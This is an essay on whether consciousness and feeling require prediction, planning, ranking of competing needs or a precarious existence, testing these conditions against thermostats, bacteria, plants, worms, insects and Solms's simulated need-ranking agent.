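Suppose a plant stores 5 units of starch per hour. After a normal 12-hour day, it has 60 units to last 12 hours, so it uses 5 an hour. If night falls after 8 hours, it has 40 units to last 16 hours, so it should use 2.5 an hour. At the normal rate, it would run out halfway through the night. Scialdone and colleagues suggested that the concentration of one substance tracks the amount of starch and the concentration of another tracks the time until dawn. If the first substance promotes the breakdown of starch and the second inhibits it, ordinary chemical reactions can divide the amount of starch by the time left.

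The plant gets the time of dawn from its internal clock, which can be wrong. In earlier experiments by Alexander Graf and colleagues, plants on a 28-hour day ran out of starch about 24 hours after the previous dawn, while it was still dark.

### Do they predict, or has selection done it for them?

Bacteria whose genes happened to link lactose with the maltose that follows it did better than others and passed the link on to their descendants. No single bacterium needs to have noticed the pattern. Once the link stopped being useful, selection removed it over hundreds of generations. In a sense the population learned, which fits the Damasios' view that such intelligence belongs more to the species than to the individual.

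Thale cress is more impressive because it uses its inherited clock and chemistry to find a rate of starch use that suits each night's starch supply and time of dusk, even on a night unlike any it has lived through. It also does well on Seth and colleagues' test, since the hypothesis that it divides its starch by the time left until dawn makes a testable prediction about how fast it will use starch after an early dusk. If having a model in this sense were enough for feeling, there would be a good case that the plant feels.

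Evolution produced even this calculation, but that doesn't separate plants from animals. A newborn turns its head and sucks when something touches its cheek because it has inherited an expectation of a nipple there, and most people believe that a newborn can feel hungry. A creature that feels can therefore have inherited expectations.

Human bodies also show that anticipation isn't enough to make a particular process felt. The body releases cortisol in the hours before a person normally wakes up, but nobody feels it happen.

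### Godfrey-Smith on spiders and corals

Peter Godfrey-Smith agrees with Seth that consciousness depends on biology, but he thinks prediction is the wrong basis for explaining it. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (2025), he accepts that prediction may be important in perception, and so in the perceptual side of experience. He objects to the more ambitious claim that everything an organism does serves to reduce surprise.

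He gives the example of a male funnel-web spider, which can live in its den for years and catch whatever walks past. Staying there reduces surprise, but no female will come to the den. To mate, the spider has to go outside, where surprises are common, so spiders that always avoided surprise would leave no descendants.

This is a version of an old puzzle about why animals that want to avoid surprise don't just sit in a dark room. Corcoran and colleagues answer that an animal in a dark room will get hungry, and that hunger is itself a growing prediction error. This works for a person in an empty room, but not for the spider, whose food comes to it. According to Godfrey-Smith, Seth answers that living things must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't a way of keeping anything the same.

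If theorists can add a prediction for anything that helps an animal to reproduce, their theory explains no behaviour, because it would fit any behaviour. They could then say, for example, that the male spider also "predicts" that it will mate, which would make staying at home the surprising option.

Godfrey-Smith's other example is corals that release their eggs and sperm into the sea. They have to time the release well so that the eggs and sperm meet those of other corals. But a coral never finds out how well it did, so better timing can't make its future signals easier to predict. Genes for good timing do become more common, so someone might reply that the *population* registers the result. Godfrey-Smith says that "prediction" then becomes a metaphor and is no longer informative about how an individual will behave. The same goes for the bacteria that prepare for maltose.

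If he is right, animals predict in order to act well, not the other way round. This leaves Seth's account of vision largely intact, but it makes prediction a less likely basis for good and bad feelings in general. Everyday examples support this. An unexpected present is pleasant, and toothache is no less unpleasant on the third day, when the sufferer expects it. A predictive theorist can say that toothache still conflicts with a deep prediction that the body is healthy. But "prediction" here means a target that the body should meet rather than a forecast, and in this sense a thermostat set to 20 °C also has a prediction.

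### Planning over possible futures

Friston proposed a stricter condition in a 2018 article, *Am I Self-Conscious?* He asked where consciousness begins if all living processes count as inference, and answered that a conscious creature has a model that extends into the future and includes the consequences of what it might do. On this view, consciousness is inference about one's own future. Mark Solms also uses the free energy principle in his theory, but emphasises the competition between needs.

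Corcoran and colleagues develop a related idea as a criterion for cognition, not for feeling. They describe increasingly sophisticated creatures, starting with a simplified *E. coli* that "expects" to be surrounded by food. It keeps swimming if the error in this expectation has fallen since the last measurement, and tumbles if the error has risen. They describe it as living in a "perpetual present".

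Next they give the creature an internal clock. It can now do the chemistry that uses the most energy at the warmest time of day, and it begins to slow down before the evening gets cold. It even becomes active at the usual time on an unusually cold morning, because it gives more weight to the daily pattern than to one cold reading. However, it doesn't consider alternatives, and is much like the plant that makes its starch last until dawn.

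A creature that plans can compare what would happen if it took different actions. Corcoran and colleagues give the example of a hungry person choosing between fast food and shopping to cook dinner. Fast food would end the hunger sooner, but she may still cook because she expects a better outcome over a longer period. To choose this way, she has to evaluate *expected* free energy, the free energy that each course of action would probably lead to. Ordinary free energy concerns only the signals she has already received.

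Requiring planning excludes thermostats and Watt governors, which respond only to the present error. It probably excludes bacteria and plants too. *E. coli* can swim straight or tumble, but as far as anyone knows it doesn't predict where each would lead. A plant calculates one rate of starch use and doesn't compare it with others.

Requiring prediction doesn't exclude machines that plan. Suppose it is 4 a.m., a house is at 16 °C, and the people in it want it to be 20 °C when they get up at 7. The heating controller has a model of the house in which the radiators warm it by 2 °C an hour, and it simulates three plans. If it starts heating now, the house will be ready an hour too early. If it starts at 6, the house will reach only 18 °C by 7. If it starts at 5, the house will reach 20 °C at 7, so it chooses that plan. Engineers call this model predictive control and have used it in factories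 for decades. The controller compares the future consequences of its own possible actions, but few people would conclude that it feels anything.

Friston might object that the controller predicts a house's future rather than its own. But a delivery robot could use the same method to choose a route that gets it back to its charger before its battery runs out. If that isn't enough to make the robot conscious, it must lack something other than planning. Seth would say that the robot isn't alive, but requiring life is different from requiring planning.

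The problem that Baltieri and colleagues raised about the governor also applies here. A theorist could describe *E. coli* as if it compared the expected results of swimming and tumbling, although nobody has found such a comparison inside the cell. An engineer, however, can read the heating controller's three plans and their predicted results from its memory. If we require a system to have a model of its possible futures, and not merely behave as if it had one, the controller meets that requirement more clearly than almost any animal.

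| Condition | Thermostat and Watt governor | Bacteria, plants and immune systems | Machines that plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing prediction error is enough | admitted | admitted | admitted |
| Anticipating changes is enough | undecided | admitted | admitted |
| Life is necessary, and not all life need be conscious (Seth) | excluded | undecided | excluded, unless they are in some sense alive |
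| Planning over possible futures is necessary and sufficient (Friston) | excluded | probably excluded | admitted |

(The immune system anticipates in the sense that memory cells prepare it for a microbe it has met before.)

A theory that makes planning necessary for feeling may also exclude some beings that feel. A newborn baby probably doesn't compare possible courses of action, but it is hard to believe that it feels no pain when a nurse pricks its heel. We can reasonably believe that the heel prick hurts without knowing whether babies plan in some rudimentary way that researchers haven't yet detected.

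## Does feeling require weighing several needs at once?

Mark Solms thinks a need becomes a feeling when a creature's innate responses can't meet it and the creature has to put it ahead of its other needs. An ordinary thermostat controls only one variable, so it never has to put one need ahead of another. But a fairly simple computer program can rank several needs, and Solms and his colleagues have written one that they think might feel.

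### When reflexes are not enough

Solms explained the idea in two talks, published as *Consciousness as Precision Optimization* (Solms, Douglass and colleagues, 2022). His example is someone in a burning building. Breathing is normally automatic, but here breathing faster doesn't help, because the air is full of carbon dioxide. She has to do something that no reflex can produce, such as going up or down the stairs. If her air hunger gets worse on the way up, she can turn round. Without the feeling, Solms says, people would behave randomly and only the lucky ones would survive.

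*Bayesian theories of consciousness*, a review of several related theories, summarizes Solms's view as the claim that feeling makes homeostatic control possible in situations the organism hasn't predicted. Solms calls consciousness "felt uncertainty".

This is a useful function for feeling, but *E. coli* does something similar with chemistry when it swims towards food. Solms could reply that chemotaxis is an inborn routine, and that feeling takes over when such routines are not enough. However, a person's tendency to keep moving towards whatever relieves her air hunger is probably inborn too.

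The theory also has to explain why people feel some needs and not others. Solms points out that we lose water and burn sugar all day without being thirsty or hungry all day. The body can handle many needs at once if it does so automatically, for example by sweating. But if sweating doesn't cool a cook enough, she has to leave the hot kitchen, so she can't stay there and eat. Solms calls this limit an "action bottleneck". One need has to take priority, and he thinks this is the one she feels.

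Which need takes priority depends partly on opportunity. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, which Solms and nine co-authors published in September 2026, gives the example of someone whose bladder fills during a long lecture. She feels the need to urinate only at the end, when she can act on it, unless it becomes acute enough to intrude earlier.

Priority explains the contrast between air hunger and blood pressure fairly well, because blood pressure rarely competes for control of what a person does. But people often seem to feel several needs at once. A hiker can be cold, hungry and footsore while giving all her attention to finding the path. Solms could say that these feelings quickly take turns, or that she feels the lower-ranked needs only faintly. But if she feels them at all, a need doesn't have to be the top priority to be felt.

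### Three features of affect

Solms and his co-authors describe three features of affect that, they argue, together amount to feeling.

The first is valence. Losing oxygen is bad for the animal in the burning building but not for the universe. They conclude that valence is subjective, in the limited sense that things are good or bad only from some creature's point of view. They contrast it with colour, since one person's red could be another's green without anyone behaving differently, whereas someone whose pleasure and pain changed places would soon make fatal choices. They concede in a footnote that this shows only that *if* an affect is conscious, its character can't vary freely. Something can also be bad for a creature that doesn't feel it, as high blood pressure is bad for people who have no symptoms.

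Affects also differ in quality. Overheating doesn't feel like suffocating, and hunger doesn't feel like sleepiness. Solms and his co-authors think this is because each need calls for its own remedy, so an animal has to tell its needs apart. They suggest this may be how felt qualities in general evolved.

The last feature is selective priority. An animal can't attend to everything, so it feels only the needs that require voluntary action and that it is uncertain about meeting. It handles the rest with fixed routines.

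They say that a system with all three features "just is" in a subjective state that has a value and a quality and stands out from its other states, which is what they mean by a feeling. A critic can accept that feelings have these features and still ask whether everything with these features feels. The answer depends a good deal on the second feature, because Solms supports it with an argument about arithmetic that also applies to machines.

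### Can needs be added together?

Solms argues that a creature can't simply add up its needs. Suppose an animal rates each need from 0 (satisfied) to 10 (fatal) and can go to either of two rooms in a burning building. In the first room it will be perfectly cool but suffocate, while in the second it will be hot and short of air but live.

| | Overheating | Suffocation | Sum | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
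| First room | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second room | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

An animal that only minimised the sum of its needs could die by neglecting one of them. Solms and his co-authors give the example of an animal whose needs to avoid flames and to get oxygen are each at 8 out of 10, for a "total need" of 16 out of 20. It could lower the total just by avoiding the flames, but it would then die for lack of oxygen.

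They are right that a plain sum fails, but a machine can avoid this mistake without feeling anything. A rule that compares only the higher scores picks the second room. Adding the squares of the scores also works here, since it gives 100 for the first room and 72 for the second. (It can fail with more needs. Scores of 10, 0 and 0 give 100, while three scores of 6 give 108.)

The safest way to handle several needs is to set a separate limit for each. A greenhouse controller can reject every setting that would take the temperature above 35 °C or the humidity above 90%, then choose the cheapest remaining setting. It will never choose a deadly temperature to get ideal humidity.

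Solms and his co-authors anticipate part of this objection. In a footnote, they grant that any organism or artificial agent must ultimately choose between courses of action by a single criterion, which in their own agent is expected free energy. They say what matters is that the agent calculates it from a model that keeps the needs distinct and makes sure that each is met. But the greenhouse controller does this too, with separate readings, separate limits and one final score.

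The argument therefore shows that a creature must keep separate records of its needs, but not that it must *feel* them differently. Solms and his co-authors say that the difference between weight and height is qualitative, while the difference between 70 kg and 90 kg is quantitative. That is true, but a spreadsheet can store weight and height in separate columns without experiencing anything. The human body also regulates blood glucose and blood acidity separately, mostly without our feeling either.

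Solms partly allows for this in Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Conversation between Mark Solms, Chris Fields, and Mike Levin 3*, an undated discussion with a physicist and a biologist, where he says that a creature that could deal with all its needs independently and at the same time would have less reason to experience them as different qualities. He compares a creature that has to rank its needs to a juggler, who must tell the balls apart, perhaps by their colours, to know which to catch next. But a juggling machine could use numbers instead of colours to tell the balls apart.

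### The agent that might fall for a false promise

Solms and his co-authors say that their agent is in many ways like any program that learns to play a computer game. It has three competing needs and stays "alive" by finding resources in a simulated world. It can't talk, so nobody can ask it how it feels. They cite a 2025 preprint by Rowan Hodson and others, about an algorithm for learning while planning, for an early version of the design.

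Simulators track the true state of the agent's body and surroundings. At each step, the agent receives only limited sensor readings and can send back only an action. It uses these readings to estimate its needs and work out which is most pressing, given the opportunities it expects. Its confidence that it is on course to survive rises and falls as it acts. Solms and his co-authors propose that this changing confidence is the physical form of the agent's affect.

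They then consider how to test for feeling. Zebrafish will return to a place where researchers have given them cocaine, even though it doesn't feed them. Zebrafish did not evolve to seek cocaine, so presumably they like how it makes them feel. At a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, experts on animal and artificial consciousness took a straw poll on which single test gives the most compelling evidence that a non-human agent is conscious, and this test got the most votes.

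The agent could behave like the zebrafish. Suppose a certain signal has always led it to water, and the researchers now produce that signal where there is no water.

1. The agent receives the signal and infers that it can relieve its thirst there.
2. It therefore gives thirst priority while it is nearby, even if another need is really more urgent.
3. Its estimate of its own condition improves, although its simulated body is no better off.
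4. It keeps returning until its real need grows large enough to override the misleading signal.

This is a prediction, and Solms and his co-authors don't report having run the test. They also say that passing it would not by itself tell us anything concrete about whether the agent has experiences. For example, an agent that felt nothing could pass if a faulty sensor registered the "cocaine" as food.

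They base their case on the mechanism instead. The agent can make this mistake only because its estimate of its body is separate from the body's true state, and they argue that this separation gives it a point of view. Even without the trick, they think the agent might feel something if someone gently pushed it away from its preferred state and it had to work out how it was doing. They also suggest that the agent might feel that it has free will, although the program runs the same way every time it starts.

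But many machines can be wrong about their own condition. A phone estimates its charge from readings such as the battery's voltage, and an old phone may report 20% just before it shuts down. Solms could reply that the phone doesn't rank several needs. A robot vacuum cleaner could do so by estimating how much charge it has left and how full its dust bin is, then choosing which to deal with first. Few people would think this made it feel.

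According to one of the paper's footnotes, the agent's uncertainty in the current version is a property of the probabilities it calculates, not something it observes. This is a further difficulty, because if consciousness is *felt* uncertainty, one would expect something in the agent to register it, and it isn't clear what does.

### How ranking helps a simulated forager

Two other papers from the same group report how well simulated agents of this general kind survive. *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, August 2026) describes an agent that looks for food and water on a grid of 36 squares. It has unreliable signals for hunger, thirst and suffocation. In the version that doesn't rank its needs by urgency, each signal is correct 65% of the time. Ranking raises the accuracy of the signal for the most urgent need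 to 90%, but lowers the accuracy of the other two to about 57%.

The ranking agent survived 41% of its trials, compared with 20% for the other agent. An agent that sharpened the signal for its *least* urgent need did worse than both. On easy layouts, an agent that always sharpened its hunger signal did as well as the ranking agent. But when hunger and thirst alternated as the more urgent need, the ranking agent did better by 23.5 percentage points. This supports Solms's view of what ranking is for, but not his view that ranking involves feeling.

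In October, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, made running out of oxygen fatal as well. The agent goes under water to drink, which relieves its thirst but uses up its oxygen. It ranks its needs by a short formula:

urgency = (full level − expected level) / full level

Suppose a program estimates its food level at 4 out of 10, its water at 7 out of 10 and its oxygen at 3 out of 6. If the urgency of each need is the fraction missing, the urgencies are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, so food comes first. If the program instead assigns equal probability to oxygen levels of 1 and 3, the expected level is 2 and the urgency is 0.67, so oxygen comes first. A program doesn't have to do more than this to rank needs under uncertainty.

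Grimbly and colleagues compared two ways for the agent to act on its needs. It can sharpen the signal for the most urgent need, or it can attach more value to food when it is hungry and to water when it is thirsty. With neither method, the agent survived for 56% of an episode on average. Sharpening the signal alone raised this to 83%, changing the values alone raised it to 67%, and doing both raised it to 94%. The rise to 67% could have been due to chance, but on 72 further layouts both methods helped on average. The second method also includes something like the greenhouse's limits. Food and water normally score between 5 and 15, but once hunger becomes critical, water scores −500.

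Neither paper reports a place-preference test or claims that the agents feel. Grimbly and colleagues point out that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so a model that behaves like an animal needn't work like one. This matters for Solms's theory because, if feeling depends on the mechanism, we need to know which mechanism accompanies feeling in humans, and we can't learn that from a simulation.

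### Do bacteria and plants rank their needs?

*E. coli* weighs good and bad signals against each other when it swims. In 1974, Julius Adler and Wung-Wai Tso exposed the bacteria to an attractant and a repellent at the same time. The bacteria approached or retreated depending on which had the stronger effect at the concentration used. Both signals act on the motors through the same protein, CheY, so the cell in effect adds them. Adding them is less dangerous than Solms's argument might suggest, because the cell controls its acidity and water content through separate feedback loops.

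On the podcast, Solms asked whether a bacterium has to prioritise its responses to different kinds of stress. The physicist Chris Fields had said that *E. coli* might have several stress responses that nothing integrates. He replied that they must still compete, because the cell has limited energy and switching on the genes for one response can interfere with another.

Bacteria set priorities among competing needs, although as far as we know no part of the cell compares them all. When *E. coli* has both glucose and lactose, it uses up the glucose first, then stops growing for a while as it makes the enzymes for lactose. A starving cell also diverts some of its machinery for reading genes from genes for growth to genes for protection against stress.

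The biologist Michael Levin suggested that there might still be a "virtual governor". He credited the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who, he said, had proposed controlling a set of unstable, linked generators by treating them as one imaginary generator. One could similarly describe a bacterium's priorities as the decisions of a single controller. But a critic can object that this controller, like the Watt governor's "predictions", exists only in the description.

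Solms also asked whether bacteria have only fixed responses or can try things out. Fields replied that their genes set an outer limit, but that bacteria can acquire new genes from one another. Solms didn't conclude that *E. coli* feels, but he said he was learning that consciousness "emerged a lot earlier than I ever thought". He also said that the kind of computation matters, not what performs it.

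Plants have to divide their resources between roots and shoots. A plant short of nitrogen grows more root, and one short of light grows more shoot. In 1972, the biologist John Thornley showed with a mathematical model that plants can do this without a central decision. Leaves supply carbon, roots supply nitrogen, and each part uses what it needs before the rest moves to the other. When nitrogen is scarce, little gets past the roots, so the shoots grow slowly and leave more carbon for the roots.

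Plants can even respond sensibly to uncertainty. In 2016, Efrat Dener, Alex Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh split the roots of pea plants between two pots with the same average level of nutrients, steady in one pot and variable in the other. The plants favoured the steady pot when the average was high, but favoured the variable pot when the average was too low for them to do well, because the variable pot gave them a chance of getting enough.

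The immune system also has competing priorities. Some helper T cells direct the attack on microbes that live inside cells, while others direct the defence against parasitic worms, and each type releases signals that hold back the other. But these priorities serve the needs of the whole body, not needs of the immune system itself.

### Worms at a copper barrier

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, but it makes choices that look much more like those Solms has in mind. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution* (Bennett, 2021) reviews experiments in which worms could reach food only by crossing a strip of copper, which they normally avoid. Whether they crossed depended on how strong the smell of food was compared with the concentration of copper. Hungry worms also approach carbon dioxide, which can be a sign of food or of predators, while well-fed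 worms avoid it.

Bennett describes how the worm's nervous system produces these choices. Food smells excite neurons that make the worm move forward, and copper excites neurons that make it turn. Each group inhibits the other, so the worm does one thing at a time. Chemicals that signal hunger or stress change how strongly its sensory neurons respond.

The worm has competing needs, an action bottleneck and a way to settle on one action. Bennett says that it has "valence", but defines this as the ability to change decisions according to internal states, which is responding to value rather than feeling it. If ranking needs were enough for feeling, *C. elegans* would feel. But the circuit could just let the stronger signal win, without estimating how thirsty or hungry the worm is or representing any uncertainty about it. If Solms's restriction requires such estimates, the worm may not meet it.

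### What would a central selector add?

A theorist could exclude bacteria and plants, and perhaps worms, by requiring that one part of the system bring together all the system's needs and choose among them. Solms thinks the periaqueductal grey, a structure in the midbrain, does this in humans. He says all the body's homeostatic systems send it the errors they haven't corrected.

He takes the idea from the neuroscientist Björn Merker, who proposed that the periaqueductal grey is one corner of a "selection triangle". Another corner, the superior colliculi, maps the animal's surroundings and so its opportunities. The third is a nearby region that starts movement. Together, these regions can compare the animal's needs with its opportunities.

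Merker's best-known evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, who are born with little or no cerebral cortex. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* quotes his account. He spent a week with five families and read more than 26,000 emails from a support group for parents and carers. The children smiled, laughed and cried in response to events, and preferred certain toys, tunes and people. Some learned to use switches to turn on their favourite toys. This makes it plausible that a child can feel without a cortex, although the evidence is behavioural and some of these children keep small amounts of cortical tissue.

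The brainstem evidence doesn't show that ranking needs produces feeling, because the brainstem also does much else, including keeping people awake. Solms adds that damage to the periaqueductal grey leaves patients awake but without any emotional response or sign of intention. This shows that the region is important, but if it selects actions, a patient without it would do nothing purposeful whether or not she felt anything.

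In 2016, the philosopher Colin Klein and the biologist Andrew Barron used Merker's work to argue that insects have experiences. They think the vertebrate midbrain supports experience because it builds a unified model of the animal's body, its needs and its position in space. They argue that insect brains do the same, and that a region called the central complex plays an important part. Hungry ants and bees return to places where they have found food, while a hungry roundworm only wanders more widely. Klein and Barron therefore doubt that roundworms have such a model.

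The jewel wasp's sting is good evidence that this part of an insect's brain helps to start actions. The wasp stings a cockroach in the head, in and around the central complex. Afterwards, the cockroach can still walk but rarely sets off by itself, and the wasp leads it to a burrow by an antenna. As with the human patients, though, this effect on behavior doesn't establish what the animal feels. The case for feeling in insects still depends on the claim that a model of this kind is enough for feeling in vertebrates.

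Requiring a central selector also does not exclude Grimbly and colleagues' agent. The agent has access to its position on the grid and a map of the food and water. It estimates its three needs, compares the expected outcomes of its possible plans, and chooses one. In some ways, it is a clearer example of central selection than any insect, because we can read its estimates and plans in the program.

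### Solms's goal and his critics' complaint

| Condition | Room thermostat | Bacteria and plants | *C. elegans* | Insects | Simulated agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking needs by any means is enough | undecided | admitted | admitted | admitted | admitted |
| Ranking estimated needs under uncertainty is enough | undecided | undecided | undecided | probably admitted | admitted |
| Central selection is necessary and sufficient | excluded | excluded | probably excluded | admitted | admitted |

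The thermostat doesn't rank needs, but this excludes it only if feeling requires ranking. Solms says that people, who have many needs, feel only the ones that take priority, but this doesn't show that a creature with only one need would feel nothing. He treats valence as common to all affects and says that differences in quality arise in creatures with several needs. This seems to leave room for a very simple creature that feels only good or bad. If so, his theory doesn't settle whether a thermostat feels, and he would have to rule it out on other grounds, such as its lack of any uncertainty about the temperature.

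Critics can say that the overgeneration objection now applies to software instead of thermostats. In *The Sims*, a computer game from 2000, characters have needs such as hunger, energy and bladder, and choose what to do partly by how urgent each need is. *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) describes game characters with hunger, thirst, stamina and morale, who switch between 14 states such as resting, hunting and fleeing. Solms could answer that such characters may read their needs directly, without any uncertainty. But a programmer could add uncertainty with a few lines of code, by making the readings unreliable and having the characters estimate the true values. It is hard to believe that this change could give the characters feelings.

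Solms's goal is to build a program that feels. He says that if he has found what causes feeling, it should be possible to build something that has it, and he quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's remark, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." So a critic can't refute him just by pointing out that his theory allows a program to feel.

Solms and his co-authors also ask researchers to agree on a test in advance, so that nobody changes the standard if the agent passes. That is fair, but they also say that the test they discuss can't establish whether the agent feels, and that we have to judge whether its mechanism could be a basis for feeling. The evidence that priority affects feeling comes from people, who already feel, so it gives us little reason to think that a program that ranks its needs feels anything.

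## Does feeling require that a system's own existence be at stake?

When a simulated agent's food level falls to zero, the program may count the agent as dead, but the computer keeps running. A room thermostat is at even less risk, since it still works when the house is cold. Some philosophers and biologists think a thermostat feels nothing for this reason. In their view, events can be good or bad only for a system that could stop existing and has to act to prevent it.

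Requiring that a system's own existence be at stake is less arbitrary than simply excluding machines. Pain, hunger and relief all involve something mattering to the one who has them, and it is hard to see what could matter to a thermostat.

### Jonas on metabolism and need

In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow argued that a machine can behave purposefully if it corrects its errors by negative feedback. One of their examples was a self-steering torpedo. Hans Jonas replied ten years later that they had confused serving a purpose with having one. The torpedo's sensors and rudder do roughly what an animal's eyes and muscles do, but an animal also has needs, which give it a reason to look and move. The torpedo serves the navy's purpose of sinking a ship, but it gains nothing by reaching its target and is destroyed when it does.

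Jonas traced need to metabolism. An organism's food becomes part of its body, whereas a car's petrol never becomes part of the engine. The organism replaces much of its matter over time while keeping its form, so it is free of any particular atoms but can't stop taking in new ones. Jonas called this "needful freedom". Seth uses another line of Jonas's as an epigraph: "The organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence." A thermostat, by contrast, can be switched off for months without harm.

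One can turn this into an argument about feeling:

1. A feeling is good or bad only if something matters to the one who has it.
2. Things matter to a system only if it has to keep acting in order to go on existing.
3. A room thermostat doesn't have to act in order to go on existing.
4. So a room thermostat has no good or bad feelings.

Even if the argument is sound, the thermostat might still have the bare, neutral experiences that Chalmers considered. The second premise is the most open to doubt. In 2002, Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela used Jonas's ideas to argue that self-producing systems have purposes of their own, and Ezequiel Di Paolo and others have developed the view since. Nathaniel Barrett objects that when these theorists define their norms explicitly, the norms are purely negative, specifying what an organism must avoid but not what it should seek. Such norms fit the experience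 of suffocation better than the pleasure of hearing a song.

A Pacific salmon stops eating, swims up a river, spawns and dies soon afterwards. If it feels drawn upstream, that feeling does nothing to keep it alive. Like Godfrey-Smith's spider, the salmon shows that something other than its own survival can matter to an animal. But the salmon has a life to lose, so having a life to lose could still be necessary for feeling.

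### Autopoiesis, adaptivity and precariousness

Theorists have made Jonas's idea more exact with three definitions, which are easy to confuse. The oldest is autopoiesis, from Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. A system is autopoietic if it is a network of processes that produce components, and these components

- keep regenerating the network that produced them, and
- make the system a distinct unit in space, as a membrane does for a cell.

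*E. coli* meets both conditions. Its ribosomes make enzymes, the enzymes help make the membrane, and the membrane keeps the ribosomes and enzymes together. Seth contrasts this with a car factory, which produces cars, not factories. A thermostat produces only a signal.

Autopoiesis is all or nothing. In 2005, Di Paolo pointed out that a cell could be autopoietic just by withstanding disturbances until one killed it, so the definition doesn't explain how the cell's situation could get better or worse while it was alive. He therefore added *adaptivity*. When an adaptive system gets close enough to its viability limits, it can, at least in some circumstances, tell changes that take it closer to the limits from changes that take it further away, and act on the difference to turn back before it reaches them.

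Let *b* be the system's distance from its nearest viability limit. If *b* is small and shrinking, an adaptive system responds to this and makes

d*b*/d*t* ≥ 0

before *b* reaches zero. The simplest homeostatic theory measured distance from a set point, and so implied that the arrival of food was bad for a bacterium. Adaptivity avoids this mistake because it measures distance from breakdown.

The laptop that cools its own processor seems to pass this test for one variable. If the processor fails at 100 °C and is at 90 °C, rising by 2 °C a minute, the fan has five minutes to cool it. Di Paolo can exclude the laptop because he applies adaptivity only to systems that already produce themselves. Without that requirement, many ordinary machines would count as adaptive.

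In an operationally closed network, every process depends on at least one other process in the network and supports at least one other. The network is *precarious* if its processes would run down without this mutual support, even if outside conditions stayed the same. In *E. coli*, a typical messenger RNA molecule, which carries the instructions for a protein, lasts a few minutes. If the cell stopped making ATP, its supply would run out within seconds. By contrast, a thermostat would probably still work after ten years in storage.

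Operational closure alone doesn't separate organisms from computers. In *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017) argue that a physical Turing machine, a very simple computer with a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape, meets the classical enactive criteria for autonomy. These criteria are operational closure and structural determinism (what happens in a system depends on its own structure). The machine forms a loop because the head changes the tape and the tape affects what the head does next. Villalobos and Dewhurst also suggest that someone could design a precarious Turing machine. If so, precariousness excludes today's computers but not all possible computers.

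### Is a candle flame precarious?

The heat of a candle flame melts wax, which rises up the wick, turns to vapour and burns, producing more heat. Hot gas rises and draws in fresh air. Each of these processes depends on the others, and if someone blows out the flame, they all soon stop. The flame is therefore at least as precarious as a bacterium, but hardly anyone thinks it feels.

Autopoiesis excludes the flame, though less cleanly than one might expect. The flame makes some of the short-lived particles that it needs in order to burn. For example, a hydrogen atom can react with an oxygen molecule:

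H + O₂ → OH + O

Both products can react again and help keep the fire going. But the flame doesn't make its wax or wick, and its edge is only where burning happens, not a structure it has produced.

Adaptivity gives a better reason to distinguish a candle flame from a living cell. A flame that leans in a draught straightens when the air is still, but it hasn't done anything to save itself. It doesn't burn more slowly to conserve the last of its wax, whereas a starving *E. coli* cell cuts back on growth and protects itself.

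*On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021) claims more generally that all self-organised systems produce local order by maximising the flow of energy or material through them, and so undermine the conditions they depend on. On this view, purposes arise only when several such processes limit and come to depend on one another. The flame undermines itself in this way, but bacteria in a flask also multiply until they run out of sugar, so the contrast between life and fire is less sharp than it looks.

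Di Paolo argued for adaptivity to explain how things could go better or worse for a living system, so a theorist who requires it as well as precariousness isn't excluding the flame by stipulation.

### Nave on the free energy principle

Kathryn Nave argues in *A Drive to Survive* (2025) that Friston's free energy principle misses what distinguishes living things. According to the principle, a system persists if a fixed list of variables stays within a limited range. She argues that this describes stable things, while organisms are inherently unstable. A cell keeps making and destroying its own parts, including parts of its boundary, because they would not last otherwise. A tadpole even changes into a frog, and would die if it stayed the same.

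If Nave is right, the principle can describe how a system stays within limits but not why it *needs* to do anything. A pendulum that comes to rest also settles into a small range of states, but it has nothing to lose. A supporter could add to the model how the cell rebuilds itself, but then, as with Markov blankets, the added biology rather than the principle would distinguish the cell from the pendulum.

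Seth is more hopeful. He suggests that the free energy that drives metabolism and the free energy that brains reduce in perception may be, in some physical sense, the same thing, though he acknowledges that Nave and others dispute the principle's larger claims. One result he relies on is Landauer's principle, which sets the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature this is

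*kT* ln 2 ≈ (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 310 × 0.69 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature in kelvin. This does connect information with energy, but the same limit applies when a phone deletes a photograph. The connection gives no reason to think that a cell has more at stake than a phone.

### Why the bacterium fits best

*E. coli* fits all three definitions almost perfectly. Its energy reserves give it a smaller safety margin than a person, who can live for weeks on stored fat. So a theorist who denies that thermostats feel because nothing is at stake for them will find it harder to exclude bacteria on the same grounds.

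The theorist could add another restriction, such as the Damasios' requirement of a nervous system. Requiring precariousness would then exclude the machines, and requiring a nervous system would exclude the cells. Feeling may have two separate requirements, but each needs its own evidence.

Human cases can't show whether precariousness is necessary for feeling or just something that everyone who feels happens to have. Researchers can study people who have lost part of the visual cortex, but they can't study a conscious person who has stopped being precarious, because every living person is precarious.

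Precariousness isn't sufficient for feeling. A patient under deep anaesthesia is still metabolising, and her life may be in more danger than usual, but she presumably feels nothing. A defender can reasonably reply that precariousness determines which systems are *able* to feel, not when they do, but then something else, probably her brain activity, must determine whether she feels anything at a given moment. Precariousness also doesn't explain why responding to value should ever involve feeling it, which is the same gap Thompson found in the argument for biopsychism.

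### Colonies and beneficiaries

Besides immune systems, Thompson mentioned insect colonies as possible autonomous systems. A honeybee colony is adaptive: its workers keep the brood at about 35 °C by shivering to warm the nest and fanning their wings to cool it. It is also precarious, because workers can't replace a lost colony by themselves and a worker on its own soon dies. The colony comes quite close to autopoiesis as well, since it produces new bees, builds its comb from wax that the bees secrete, and seals gaps in the nest with resin.

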